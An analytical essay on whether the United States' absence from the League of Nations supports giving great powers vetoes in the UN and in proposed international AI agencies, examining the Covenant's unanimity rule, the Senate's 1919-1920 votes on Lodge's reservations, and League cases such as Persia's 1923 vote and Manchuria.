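# The United States' absence from the League of Nations as an argument for great-power vetoes

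## The argument from American absence, and the terms it uses

The League of Nations was an organisation of states that tried to keep the peace between the two world wars. The US Capitol Visitor Center calls the American president Woodrow Wilson its "primary architect", yet the United States never joined, because the Senate rejected the treaty that contained the League's founding document. In 1945 the United States joined the League's successor, the United Nations, in which five states can each veto the most important decisions. Writers on the United Nations often argue that its planners learned from the League that the strongest states will stay out of a world body unless it guarantees them a veto. The same reasoning now appears in proposals for an international agency to control artificial intelligence (AI).

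### The League, the United Nations and the veto

Wilson proposed a "general association of nations" in January 1918, as the last of the Fourteen Points, his terms for ending the First World War. The peace conference in Paris turned the idea into the Covenant, a text of 26 articles that forms Part I of the Treaty of Versailles and came into force with it on 10 January 1920. The US State Department's annotated edition, *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*, sets out members' obligations. They agreed to bring any dispute that might lead to war before arbitrators, a court or the League itself, and to wait three months after the ruling or report before fighting. They agreed to cut off trade with any member that went to war in breach of these promises. In Article 10 they promised to respect one another's territory and independence and to preserve them against outside attack. The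 League had its seat in Geneva and dissolved itself in April 1946.

The League's two main organs were the Assembly, in which every member had one vote, and the Council, a small executive body. The Council had permanent seats for the chief victors of the war (the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan) and temporary seats for members that the Assembly chose. Belgium, Brazil, Spain and Greece held the first four temporary seats, and the number rose to eleven by 1936. The drafters took American membership so much for granted that Article 5 had the president of the United States summon the first meeting of both organs, but the United States never joined and its seat stayed empty. Germany gained a permanent seat in 1926 and the Soviet Union in 1934. Japan, Germany and Italy later withdrew, the League expelled the Soviet Union, and by the end of 1939 Britain and France were the only permanent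 members left.

The United Nations took over the League's purpose. Fifty nations signed its founding treaty, the Charter, in San Francisco on 26 June 1945, and it came into force on 24 October. All 193 current members sit in the General Assembly, whose resolutions carry political weight but are not binding. The Security Council is responsible for peace and security, and the Charter gives it more authority than the Covenant gave the League Council. When a member came under attack, the League Council could "advise" the others on how to meet their obligation and "recommend" what forces they should contribute. Members of the United Nations agree, in Article 25 of the Charter, to "accept and carry out" the Security Council's decisions. The Security Council can impose sanctions and authorise the use of force, according to *UN Security Council*, a background paper from the Council on Foreign Relations,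 an American think tank.

The Security Council has fifteen members. The General Assembly elects ten of them for two-year terms, up from six in 1945. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China are permanent members. The United Nations' published text of the Charter still lists the Soviet Union and the Republic of China, the state whose government moved to Taiwan in 1949. The People's Republic of China took over the Chinese seat in 1971, and Russia took over the Soviet seat in 1991.

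A veto is the power of one member to block a decision that the others support. James (2023) points out in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* that the word appears in neither the Covenant nor the Charter. In both treaties the power follows from the voting rule. Article 27 of the Charter lets any nine members settle a question of procedure, but every other decision needs nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". An embargo supported by fourteen members therefore fails if France votes against it, but passes if the only vote against comes from Brazil, sitting in an elected seat. In the League, most decisions of the Council and the Assembly needed the agreement of everyone present, so any member present could block them. James counts as many as 15 vetoes in the Council and 58 in the Assembly.

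The default outcome is what happens when a body fails to reach a decision. A veto only blocks a proposal, so its effect depends on the default. In the Security Council, the default is usually that things go on as they were, without sanctions or authorised force. An abstention rule bars a state from voting on a dispute to which it is a party. The Charter adopts this rule only in part. A permanent member must abstain when the Council votes on the peaceful settlement of its own dispute, but it may vote on, and therefore veto, sanctions or force against itself.

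### Five claims

The South African judge Richard Goldstone, a former chief prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda, stated the argument briefly in the foreword to a 2020 book on the veto. Goldstone wrote that there was "no question" that without permanent seats and the veto, China, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States "would not have joined the newly forming organization". James quotes this sentence as typical of the way people present the veto as already settled, and counters that the number of vetoes, their holders and their scope could all have been different. Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, likewise calls the veto the "sine qua non" of the founding of the United Nations in *The Veto* (2015), because it secured the participation of the most powerful states.

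Neither statement mentions the League. The full argument, with the League as its evidence and AI as its latest application, runs through five claims:

1. The absence of the United States crippled the League.
2. The United States stayed out because the League did not protect its freedom of action.
3. A veto gives that protection.
4. A body that its strongest members can block is better than one they do not join.
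5. The same holds for an international AI agency.

Each claim depends on the ones before it. If the United States stayed out of the League over something a veto would not have addressed, then offering it a veto would not have brought it in, and the League's history would be no guide to what the planners of 1945 had to concede, or to what the designers of an AI agency have to concede now.

The first claim has a weaker and a stronger form. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Senate Rejection of the Treaty of Versailles* says that American absence "handicapped" the League's work. The Council's *Creation of the United Nations* goes further and lists that absence first among four causes that "doomed" the League. The others are the need for unanimity, weak tools for punishing aggressors, and members' reluctance to put collective security before their own interests. The usual explanation is that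 the League's main means of punishing aggressors was the trade embargo, and a state under embargo could still trade with the United States, the largest economy in the world.

Unanimity is on that list too, which explains why the argument ends with vetoes for only a few great powers. The leaders of the Second World War, as James describes them, thought that the League had suffered from "too many vetoes" as well as from the absence of an economic power like the United States. A veto for only a handful of the strongest states was an answer to both complaints. Someone who considered only the American absence might instead conclude that every state should have a veto, so that none has a reason to stay away.

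In the second claim, freedom of action means a state's ability to decide for itself, case by case, whether to fight, impose an embargo or take sides. Van der Merwe and Hadshar make the claim most bluntly in *Research note on the UN Charter*, which the research group Forethought published with the governance of advanced AI in mind. They write that the US Congress made clear that it required a veto, and that it had "scuppered" the League because the League lacked one. They offer this in passing, as one of several reasons for thinking some sort of veto was close to inevitable in 1945. They describe the whole note as rough because it rests on 20 hours of work and no specialist reviewed it.

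The third claim, that a veto protects freedom of action, rests on Article 25 of the Charter, which obliges states to carry out the Security Council's decisions. A state under that obligation gives up part of its freedom unless no decision can pass without its consent. A veto therefore lets a permanent member bind others without ever being bound against its will. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the American, British and Soviet leaders agreed to this arrangement at Yalta in February 1945 to address the worry that any of them "could be forced to enter a conflict against their will". That worry was more concrete then than it is today because, as van der Merwe and Hadshar note, governments at first imagined that the United Nations would have a serious military force of its own.

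Those who make Claim 4 accept that vetoes do harm but argue that the alternative is worse. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) blames disagreements among the permanent members for well over a decade of blocked action on Syria and for weak engagement on Myanmar, Sudan, Ukraine and the Middle East. But a Security Council that cannot act against Russia or the United States can still act where the five permanent members agree or do not much care, and the Council on Foreign Relations says the United Nations' main security successes have come in such smaller conflicts. The wider United Nations has also helped to eradicate smallpox and feed people in famines. On this view, a body without the great powers would have lacked the means for much of this and would have been no better able to restrain them.

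The last claim applies the reasoning to AI. An international AI agency is a proposed treaty body that would set rules for advanced AI, inspect compliance with them, or both. In most detailed plans, it would regulate compute, the specialised computing power that developers need to train and run AI systems. Under these plans, the agency would limit how much compute may go into one system, track the chips, and send inspectors to the data centres that hold them.

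No such agency exists, though there is pressure for something like it. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reported that on 23 November 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres asked UN members to set up a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, by the following year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty that would ban the training of AI systems above a fixed amount of computation. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that regards AI far beyond human ability as a threat to human survival.

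The draft gives control to an Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China. The Council sets policy, adopts the budget and appoints the head of a technical body that does the daily work. It acts only by consensus, and either state can veto the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues justify this much as Goldstone justifies the Security Council. They argue that most frontier AI development takes place in these two countries, so no agreement is viable unless both are parties to it, and that both countries' strategic interests "must be accommodated". They cite precedents for the Council itself from arms control, not from the League. Someone who did appeal to the League would argue that an agency offering Washington or Beijing less than this would meet the same fate as the organisation that Wilson designed and the Senate rejected.

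### The veto that came with the American seat

The United States would have had a veto in the League. Article 5's unanimity rule would have let it block most decisions in the Assembly and in the Council, where a permanent seat was waiting for it. This is a problem for the second claim, whatever the senators' motives were, because that claim attributes American absence to a lack of protection, and the third claim identifies the missing protection as the veto.

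James asks what a future Council member could have had against the League if every state had such a veto, and answers that it was Article 10. The promise to preserve other members' territory and independence was an automatic obligation, meaning it bound a member by the treaty's own terms, without any later vote. A veto can block a decision that a body has yet to take, but it can't remove a duty that a state accepted when it joined. An American delegate could have voted down whatever the League Council advised about an invaded country, and the American promise to that country would still have stood. According to James, opponents of the Covenant feared that such a promise would oblige them to defend poorly defined colonial claims and contested borders.

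Van der Merwe and Hadshar's remark that the League lacked a veto does not accurately describe the Covenant's voting rules. A narrower claim would be that the League's veto failed to protect American freedom of action in one respect, against duties such as those in Article 10. This supports the argument for great-power vetoes only if such duties kept the United States out, and if the 1945 veto gave a protection against them that the League's veto had not.

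## How the Senate kept the United States out of the League

An American president can sign a treaty, but needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting to ratify it and bind the country. The Senate of 1919 had 96 members, so if everyone voted, 33 could defeat the Treaty of Versailles and the Covenant with it. Republicans held 49 seats and Wilson's Democrats 47, so even if every Democrat supported the treaty, Wilson needed 17 Republicans.

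Senators fell into four loose camps. Most Democrats followed Wilson and wanted to approve the treaty as it stood. The mild reservationists, Republicans such as Porter McCumber of North Dakota, wanted to join the League but specify exactly what the United States was promising. They planned to do this through reservations, which are conditions a state attaches to its consent to a treaty to limit what it accepts. The strong reservationists wanted to use reservations to remove some of the promises. Their leader was Henry Cabot Lodge of Massachusetts, the Republican majority leader and chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee. The irreconcilables opposed membership on any terms. The Council on Foreign Relations counts a dozen of them, while historians often list sixteen, including two Democrats.

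### Wilson's defence of Article 10

The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and Article 10 would have committed the United States in advance to protect every other member against attack. If a member were attacked, Congress would have had to either vote for a war it had not chosen or break the country's commitment. This was Lodge's main concern and the subject of most of the argument between Wilson and the Senate.

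Wilson gave his fullest answer on 19 August 1919, when sixteen members of the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations questioned him at the White House. The committee's transcript, *Treaty of Peace with Germany* (1919), shows that he based part of his defence on the American veto. He said the League Council could only advise members on how to fulfil Article 10, and its advice had to be unanimous, so it could give none without an American vote. The exception was when the United States was a party to the matter, in which case "the trouble is hers anyhow". Governments could reject even unanimous advice. Wilson said Article 10 was "a moral, not a legal, obligation", which Congress would stay free to interpret case by case. He also called Article 10 the backbone of the Covenant and thought that without it the League would be little more than a debating society.

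William Borah of Idaho, the best-known irreconcilable, asked whether an undisputed invasion would create a legal duty. Wilson conceded a legal duty to apply the Covenant's "automatic punishments", though not to go to war. He was referring to Article 16, which imposed an embargo on members that went to war in breach of the Covenant. McCumber asked whether the United States could decline to join such an embargo. "In that we would have no choice," Wilson replied. The embargo was therefore another automatic obligation that the United States could not veto.

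Philander Knox of Pennsylvania, a former secretary of state, then asked about an invasion that only force could repel. Wilson answered that the United States would have no legal obligation to fight but "an absolutely compelling moral obligation". McCumber warned him that a number of senators and much of the public already believed that America would be morally bound to follow the League Council's advice without using its own judgement. He suggested a reservation to make clear that Congress could decide for itself, and that declining the advice would not break the agreement.

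Wilson had just described Article 10 in much the same way, but he opposed including that interpretation in the Senate's resolution of ratification. He thought other governments, including Germany's, would then have to accept the Senate's wording, and he expected several to add reservations of their own. He preferred to state the United States' understanding of its obligation separately, which would have left this reassuring interpretation out of the document binding the country. Lodge thought the difficulty was exaggerated. As he understood diplomatic practice, a reservation affected only the state that made it, and other governments accepted it by staying silent. Wilson said that the authorities disagreed.

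### What the reservations asked for

In November 1919 the Senate voted on a resolution to which Lodge had attached fourteen reservations (Lodge, 1919, *The Senate and the League of Nations*). Under the second, the United States accepted "no obligation to preserve the territorial integrity or political independence" of other countries, nor any to use its forces under the treaty, "unless in any particular case the Congress" voted to do so. Wilson and Lodge both left the decision on war to Congress, but Wilson kept a standing promise that Congress could honour or break, while Lodge's wording made no promise until Congress chose to make one.

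Charles Thomas, a Colorado Democrat, proposed a version closer to McCumber's suggestion. Under it, only Congress could send American forces to enforce Article 10, and a refusal would not violate the treaty. The Senate rejected this by 48 votes to 36 on 10 November, according to Voteview's database of congressional roll calls (*66th Congress > Senate > Vote 76*).

The drafters had already changed the Covenant in response to several other objections. After senators and congressmen complained about the first draft in early 1919, Wilson took their points back to Paris, and the drafters added language on withdrawal, domestic questions and the Monroe Doctrine, the American policy since 1823 of opposing European intervention in the Americas. The remaining dispute was over who would apply the new language.

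Article 1 let a member leave after two years' notice if it had fulfilled its international obligations. Borah asked Wilson who would decide whether it had, and Wilson answered, "Nobody." Warren Harding of Ohio, who won the presidency the following year, pointed out that the text hardly implied this. Lodge's first reservation made the United States the "sole judge" of whether it had met its obligations. It also let Congress give notice by concurrent resolution, which needs no presidential signature. The Senate adopted the reservation by 50 votes to 35, according to Voteview.

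Domestic questions raised a similar difficulty. Under Article 15, the League Council could make no recommendation on a dispute over a purely domestic matter, but the Council decided whether a matter was domestic. Wilson considered this safe because no serious student of international law doubted that immigration and tariffs were domestic. Lodge's fourth reservation gave the decision to the United States alone and listed immigration, labour and tariffs among the subjects it covered. The fifth put the Monroe Doctrine "wholly outside the jurisdiction" of the League and made the United States the doctrine's only interpreter.

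The remaining objection was about voting. Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Africa and India each had a vote in the Assembly, so the British Empire had six votes and the United States one. Lodge's committee first tried to amend the treaty, which would have changed the text for every signatory. According to Voteview, the Senate rejected an amendment to give America as many votes as any empire by 40 to 38 on 27 October, and two days later rejected by 47 to 36 a rule barring parties to a dispute from voting on it in the Assembly. Lodge then addressed the same complaint in his fourteenth reservation, under which the United States would not be bound by any League decision in which a member and its dominions had together cast more than one vote.

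Lodge's other reservations covered matters such as the League's budget, arms limits and Japan's claim to former German rights in the Chinese province of Shantung. Seven of the fourteen reservations left some decision to Congress, including who could represent the United States at the League and whether the country would pay the League's expenses. These provisions limited the president as well as the League. Wesley Jones, a Republican from Washington state, went further and proposed requiring the American member of the League Council to get Congress's authority before consenting to anything that might involve American forces. This would have put the American veto partly under Congress's control, but the Senate rejected the proposal by 50 to 34, according to Voteview.

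Borah thought the reservations and the veto were equally useless. Just before the vote on 19 November, in the debate reprinted in *The Senate and the League of Nations*, he answered the claim that unanimity would protect the United States by saying "it does not protect us". Prussia, Austria and Russia had been unanimous when they divided Poland, and the Allies had been unanimous in giving Shantung to Japan, which had threatened not to sign the treaty otherwise. He believed that great powers with territory to trade would always reach agreement, and that a single American delegate, acting for 110 million people, would vote with them rather than use the veto. Congress would then keep only "the bare technical right to refuse".

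### The roll calls

On 15 November, the Senate invoked cloture, a rule for ending debate, for the first time in its history, according to the US Senate's account. As senators prepared to vote on the 19th, they had a letter from Wilson to Gilbert Hitchcock, the Nebraska Democrat who managed the treaty in the Senate. In it, Wilson called Lodge's resolution a "nullification of the treaty" and asked the treaty's supporters to vote against it.

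The Senate voted three times that day and once more the following March:

| Date | What the Senate voted on | For | Against | Needed | Short by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 1919 | Treaty with Lodge's fourteen reservations | 39 | 55 | 63 | 24 |
| 19 November 1919 | The same resolution, reconsidered | 41 | 51 | 62 | 21 |
| 19 November 1919 | Treaty without reservations | 38 | 53 | 61 | 23 |
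| 19 March 1920 | Treaty with fifteen revised reservations | 49 | 35 | 56 | 7 |

*Reject Peace Pact at Closing Session*, a newspaper report of the time, says the second vote came after Democrats had spent several hours trying and failing to win over some of the mild reservationists. Later accounts sometimes get the date or the count wrong. The US Capitol Visitor Center dates the vote on the unreserved treaty to 20 November and prints the March result as 35–49. Voteview dates the vote on the unreserved treaty to 19 November, and The News & Observer (1919), a North Carolina daily, reported on the morning of the 20th that the Senate had rejected every attempt to ratify and adjourned. The Congressional Record (1920) gives the March result as 49 yeas and 35 nays, with every senator's name.

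In November, Wilson's Democrats and the irreconcilables defeated the version with reservations, which received 39 votes. The reservationists and the irreconcilables then defeated the version without them, which received 38. McCumber was the only Republican who voted for the treaty as Wilson had signed it. Almost no senator voted for both versions, so well over two-thirds of the Senate had voted to enter the League on some terms, although neither version won a simple majority.

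Senators of both parties spent two weeks in January looking for a compromise and failed. When the treaty returned to the floor, Lodge eased one condition. The November resolution had required at least three of the four main allies (Britain, France, Italy and Japan) to accept the reservations in writing. The Senate had adopted that requirement by only 48 to 40, by Voteview's count. Under the March resolution, the allies' silence would count as acceptance.

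The reservations mostly became stricter. The second now also ruled out any duty under Article 10 to use American resources or "any form of economic discrimination". The Senate adopted it by 56 to 26 on 15 March and confirmed it by 54 to 26 three days later (Voteview). The fourteenth, which passed by 57 to 20 (Voteview), now required an amendment to the Covenant giving the United States as many votes as any empire. Peter Gerry, a Rhode Island Democrat, added a fifteenth supporting Irish self-government, which passed by 38 to 36 (Voteview). On 8 March Wilson had again written to Hitchcock, opposing all reservations except those that only interpreted the text.

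### Seven votes short

On 19 March 84 senators voted, so the resolution needed 56 votes and received 49. The Hokitika Guardian's *Ratification Defeated* (1920), a cabled report in a New Zealand newspaper, gives the division by party, and the names in the Congressional Record confirm it:

| | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 28 | 12 |
| Democrats | 21 | 23 |
| Total | 49 | 35 |

All twelve Republicans who voted no were irreconcilables, as were two of the Democrats, Thomas and James Reed of Missouri. Most of the other 21 Democrats who voted no wanted the League and were following Wilson's wishes. If seven of those 21 had changed sides, the resolution would have passed by 56 to 28, exactly two-thirds. It would also have passed if eleven of them had stayed away, because it needed only two-thirds of the senators voting.

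The twelve senators who did not vote would not have changed the result. The Congressional Record reports how each would have voted, eight for the resolution and four against. They had paired, an informal practice in which absent or abstaining senators cancel one another out. Because ratification required two votes in favour for every vote against, each absent opponent was matched with two supporters. If all 96 senators had voted, the result would have been 57 to 39, seven votes short of the 64 needed for ratification.

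Hitchcock asked for a day's delay so that Wilson and the Senate could try one last time to agree. Lodge refused, and the Senate voted 47 to 37 to send the treaty back to Wilson. Joseph Robinson of Arkansas, another Democrat, moved to reconsider the defeat. The Senate voted 43 to 34 against setting his motion aside, but it never voted on ratification again.

### Principle, party and Wilson's refusal

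Objections of principle explain why the irreconcilables opposed the treaty and why it could not pass as Wilson had signed it. The second reservation, which qualified Article 10, won more than two-thirds of the votes cast in March, so its supporters had far more than the one-third needed to block the treaty without it. But most of them were willing to join the League with the reservation in place, and 28 Republicans voted to do so. Objections to Article 10 therefore explain the demand for reservations better than they explain the final defeat.

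Partisanship and personal dislike made agreement harder. Wilson took no leading Republican to Paris, and Lodge said he had never expected to hate anyone in politics as he hated Wilson. In Teaching American History's *Wilson's Failure?*, history teacher Rusty Eder infers that Lodge never intended the treaty to pass, because he knew Wilson would refuse the reservations. Lodge's haste to return the treaty fits that reading, but his easing of the terms for allied acceptance fits it less well, as do his votes for the treaty with reservations in November and March.

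The Senate also rejected conditions that looked designed to wreck the treaty. According to Voteview, it voted 56 to 36 against exempting every question that the United States judged to affect its "honor and interest", and 57 to 16 against a proposal from Reed to disclaim any military obligation under the treaty without letting Congress decide otherwise. Lodge's private intentions matter less given these votes, because enough Republicans were prepared to ratify in March that Democratic votes settled the outcome.

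Wilson's poor health at most partly explains his refusal to compromise, because he held much the same position before his stroke. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes him saying in July 1919 that the Senate "must take its medicine". In August, at the White House, he rejected even a reservation that restated his own view of Article 10. He had a major stroke in early October, after a speaking tour of more than eight thousand miles in support of the League, and kept its effects from Congress and the public. The stroke may well have left him less able to bargain.

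Wilson's refusal to compromise best explains the result of the last vote. Irvine Lenroot, a Republican from Wisconsin, said on the floor that day that the treaty could not pass with Lodge's reservations until Wilson allowed Democrats to vote for it. The vote count supports this, since Wilson needed to release only a third of the 21 Democrats. Britain and France had by then indicated that they would accept Lodge's terms.

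Even with the votes of seven rebellious Democrats, the treaty might not have been ratified without Wilson's support. The president ratifies a treaty after the Senate consents to it, and Wilson could have refused to do so on terms that he believed nullified it. Robinson had predicted in November that Wilson would probably refuse to seek the allies' agreement to the reservations.

American absence was highly contingent in March 1920, and it depended more on Wilson's choice than on the votes of seven senators. Some evidence suggests that the resistance ran deeper. In 1935, according to the US State Department, the Senate voted 52 to 36 to join the Permanent Court of International Justice, the court associated with the League. That was again seven votes short of two-thirds, even though Wilson and Lodge were long dead and the court had no power to send American troops anywhere. The membership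 on offer in 1920 was also limited, because the second reservation would have released the United States from the automatic promise to defend other members, which Wilson considered the League's backbone.

### Which objections a voting rule could have met

A different voting rule could have met the complaint about the British Empire's six votes, either by giving the United States as many or by counting the empire as one. It could also have helped with domestic questions and the Monroe Doctrine. The Covenant disregarded the parties' votes when the League Council reported on a dispute, so the United States could not have blocked a report on its own quarrel with, say, Japan over immigration. A right to vote in its own disputes would have let it do so. Lodge's reservations went further and would have removed these subjects from the League's authority altogether.

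Voting rules had no bearing on the dispute over withdrawal, which was about who would judge a departing member's conduct. Changing those rules also could not have removed the duties in Articles 10 and 16, because they applied without a vote. The drafters would have had to exempt the United States from those duties, as Lodge proposed, or make them depend on a decision that the United States could block. The UN Charter of 1945 is closer to the second approach.

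The senators' concern for Congress's powers was even harder to satisfy through a veto, because the delegate who held it in the League Council would have taken instructions from the president. Much of Lodge's programme aimed to stop the president from committing the country alone, and the Senate kept to that aim after Wilson left office. When it approved a separate peace with Germany in October 1921, it required an Act of Congress before anyone could represent the United States in any body that the treaty authorised the country to join.

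## The League's unanimity rule and the veto America would have had

Article 5 of the Covenant required unanimity for most decisions of the Council and the Assembly, so any member voting there, whether Britain or Panama, could defeat most proposals alone. Only members represented at the meeting counted, so a member could not block a proposal by staying away.

Abstaining did not block a decision either, because the Council disregarded abstentions when it counted votes, according to a guide published for its hundredth session (League of Nations, 1938). A government that disliked a proposal but did not want to defeat it could therefore abstain. The Council seldom called the roll. Its president usually asked whether anyone had observations and took silence as agreement. Delegates probably used their power to object mostly while negotiating the text.

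Article 5 also let a simple majority settle matters of procedure, including the appointment of committees of inquiry. Members sometimes disagreed about what counted as procedure. In October 1931, when the Council wanted to invite the United States to its discussions of Manchuria, the Japanese delegate, Yoshizawa, argued that the invitation needed unanimity. According to TIME's *International World Waltz*, Aristide Briand of France, who was presiding, ruled that a majority was enough. When Yoshizawa objected again, Briand announced that the Council had "Decided unanimously, excepting for one vote".

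The Covenant made other exceptions, such as letting two-thirds of the Assembly admit a new member without a vote in the Council. The Assembly added its own exception in 1921. *The League of Nations and Unanimity* (1925), an article published by the American Society of International Law, describes a ruling that let a bare majority "recommend" something but required unanimity for the Assembly to "take the view" that something was so.

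### Why the drafters chose unanimity

In 1919, traditional diplomacy still normally required unanimity. A treaty bound only the states that accepted it, and governments saw international conferences as places to negotiate agreements, not to pass laws. A majority vote would have imposed an obligation on a state that had refused it. James cites Sydney Bailey and Sam Daws, who wrote a standard work on the Security Council's procedure, for the unanimity rule.

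Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* traces majority voting to the technical unions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, which handled narrow subjects such as the post. According to the overview, unanimity makes it easier to persuade states to join, because the other members have little chance to exploit them. Members also tend to comply with what they have agreed to, but decisions come slowly.

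Lawyers knew the risks of unanimity from older examples. *The League of Nations and Unanimity* cites the parliament of Aragon, where until 1591 one dissenter could stop a tax or a law, and Poland, whose failure to abandon unanimity contributed to its destruction. It also cites the Geneva Protocol of 1924, a proposed addition to the Covenant that would have let two-thirds of the Council make some decisions, as evidence that people with practical work to do will try to escape the rule.

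### Disputes, embargoes and expulsion

Article 15 dealt with serious disputes that the parties had not taken to arbitration or a court. The Council first tried to settle them. If it failed, it published a report with recommendations, which needed only a majority vote. The report had legal force only if every Council member outside the dispute agreed to it, in which case all League members promised not to go to war with a party that followed the recommendations. The parties could vote, but their votes did not count towards unanimity.

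Under Article 15, if the members outside the dispute disagreed, every League member kept the right to take whatever action it considered necessary "for the maintenance of right and justice". By default, states were therefore free to fight once the three-month waiting period had passed.

Either party could have the dispute moved to the Assembly. An Assembly report needed the support of every Council member and a majority of the other League members, again excluding the parties. Any Council member, permanent or elected, could therefore still veto a report on other states' disputes, but no other League member could block one alone.

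The trade embargo in Article 16 did not require a vote, and the Covenant gave no body the task of declaring a breach. In 1921 the Assembly adopted an amendment under which the Council would give an opinion on whether a breach had occurred, without counting the votes of the accused state or its victim. According to the US State Department's annotated Covenant, the amendment was still awaiting ratification when the League dissolved. The Council's task under Article 16 was to recommend what armed forces each member should contribute.

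The same article let the Council expel a member that had violated the Covenant if all the other members represented on the Council agreed. The Soviet Union's permanent seat therefore did not protect it from expulsion after it invaded Finland in 1939. The Council expelled it on 14 December by a vote recorded as unanimous, although China, Greece and Yugoslavia abstained and Iran and Peru were absent.

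The Covenant expressly excluded the parties' votes only for reports under Article 15 and for expulsions. The League acknowledged in its guide that there was disagreement over whether those votes counted under other articles, including Articles 10 and 11.

### Persia's vote in 1923

Canada's delegate opposed Article 10 at the Paris peace conference and asked the first Assembly to repeal it in 1920, according to a Canadian speech preserved by the National Library of New Zealand. In 1922 Canada proposed two amendments to limit what the article required. The League of Nations' *Amendment to Article 10 of the Covenant* (1923) lists the many governments that sent comments, including Persia (now Iran).

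By the September 1923 Assembly the amendments had no chance of passing, so the Canadians settled for a resolution interpreting Article 10. It would have let each member's constitutional authorities decide how far it had to use its armed forces to defend another member. That was close to what Senator McCumber had wanted the United States to put in its ratification. Some smaller states, Persia above all, objected to anything that might weaken the guarantee, as the New Zealand delegate recorded in a report also held by the National Library of New Zealand.

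When the Assembly voted on 25 September, a large number of members supported the resolution, including all the principal powers. Many others abstained, and only Persia voted against. The resolution failed because such a question needed unanimity. The New Zealand delegate added that even if passed, it would have had only moral force, and that the Canadians were content to treat the vote as the Assembly's opinion.

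Vetoing a change leaves existing duties in force. Persia used its vote to keep other states' obligations in place, against the wishes of every great power in the League. An American delegate trying to narrow Article 10 would have met the same obstacle, because any one member could have blocked the change.

### Manchuria in the Council and the Assembly

Japanese troops began to occupy Manchuria, in north-eastern China, in September 1931. China appealed to the League under Article 11, which allowed the League to take any action it thought "wise and effectual to safeguard the peace of nations". On 30 September the Council passed a resolution recording Japan's promise that, as soon as Japanese lives and property were safe, it would withdraw its troops to the railway zone, the strip of land along the line that Japan controlled.

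The troops stayed, and on 24 October the Council voted on a stricter text. The Spectator's *The League and Manchuria* reported that the text called on Japan to begin withdrawing at once and finish by 16 November, while China protected Japanese interests in the area. Thirteen states voted for it and Japan voted against. Papers Past's *No Agreement*, a press report from the time, names the thirteen, and they match the League's list of Council members at that date. China was one of the thirteen, so the twelve members outside the dispute were unanimous.

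That vote would have been enough under Article 15, but the resolution failed because Japan's vote counted under Article 11. The Irish delegate Seán Lester reported to Dublin two days later that the parties were "not, in consequence, bound by the resolution". *Letter from Seán Lester to Joseph P. Walshe* (Lester, 1931) also notes that this was the first roll call on a draft resolution that he could find in more than eleven years of public Council meetings. The Spectator found it hard to believe that Japan could be indifferent to such near-unanimity, but Japan kept its troops in Manchuria.

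China then took the dispute to the Assembly under Article 15. On 24 February 1933 the Assembly voted on a report that called for Japanese troops to withdraw and for members not to recognise Manchukuo, the state Japan had set up in Manchuria. TIME gave the result as 42 to 1, with Siam (now Thailand) abstaining and thirteen members absent or not voting, which accounts for all 57 members the League had at the time.

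The tally resembles the Council's in 1931, but Japan's vote no longer counted. With China and Japan excluded, the report needed the votes of all twelve other Council members and a majority of the 43 members outside the Council. None of the absent states was on the Council, so all twelve had voted in favour, along with 29 of the 43. The Assembly's president, Paul Hymans of Belgium, declared the vote unanimous.

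The Japanese delegation walked out, and on 27 March Japan gave its two years' notice of withdrawal from the League. James merges separate events when he writes that Japan vetoed a condemnation over Manchuria and left the League. Japan blocked a call to withdraw its troops in 1931 and remained a member, then left after a 1933 condemnation that it could not block.

### What an American delegate could have blocked

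Under these rules, an American delegate's power to block decisions would have varied from article to article:

| Matter | Agreement needed | Could the United States have blocked it? | Default outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to protect other members (Article 10) | None | No | The duty applied |
| Advice on how to fulfil that duty (Article 10) | Whole Council | Yes | The duty applied, without common advice |
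| Joint action to prevent war (Article 11) | Everyone present | Yes, perhaps even in its own dispute | No joint action |
| Binding report on other states' dispute (Article 15) | Whole Council except the parties | Yes | Members free to act as they saw fit |
| Binding report on its own dispute (Article 15) | Whole Council except the parties | No | Members free to act as they saw fit |
| Trade embargo (Article 16) | None | No | The embargo was due |
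| Recommendation of armed forces (Article 16) | Whole Council | Yes | No forces recommended |
| Expulsion of a member (Article 16) | Rest of the Council | Yes, except its own | The member stayed |
| Admission of a new member (Article 1) | Two-thirds of the Assembly | No | The applicant stayed out |

If Hungary had invaded Romania in 1925 and the United States had been a League member, the American delegate could have blocked any advice on how to help Romania, any joint step under Article 11 and any recommendation to send troops. The United States would still have promised to preserve Romania's territory. If Hungary had attacked without first submitting the dispute to arbitration, a court or the Council, the United States would also have had to impose an embargo on Hungary.

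A dispute involving the United States itself could have been more dangerous. If it had quarrelled with Britain and the rest of the Council had unanimously made recommendations that Britain accepted, an American attack on Britain would have broken the Covenant. Every other member would then have had to stop trading with the United States.

The American veto might also have differed slightly from the one Wilson described to senators. According to *The League of Nations and Unanimity*, the Institute of International Law, a learned society, later held that a majority of the Council could give advice under Article 10. On that reading, the Council could have advised the United States over its objection, though the advice would not have been binding. But Japan's success in 1931 suggests that an American delegate could have blocked action under Article 11 even in a dispute to which the United States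 was a party.

### The claim that the Senate wanted a veto

The League's unanimity rule contradicts van der Merwe and Hadshar's statement that Congress rejected the League because it lacked a veto. According to F. P. Walters's history of the League, quoted by James, the veto was "in part intended to forestall opposition in the American Senate". If Walters is right, the drafters had already tried in 1919 the remedy that the planners of 1945 supposedly learned from the League's failure, and it did not persuade the Senate.

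Senators could hardly have overlooked the American veto. When Warren Harding asked what would happen if the Council called for troops to defend Italy, Gilbert Hitchcock, a supporter of the treaty, pointed out that the American delegate would have to concur. Wilson agreed that "we would always in such case advise ourselves". The transcript of the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations shows that William Borah, who opposed the League outright, did not dispute this but objected that it moved the decision from Congress to "one individual who sits on the council". Hitchcock replied that Congress would still decide after the delegate had voted.

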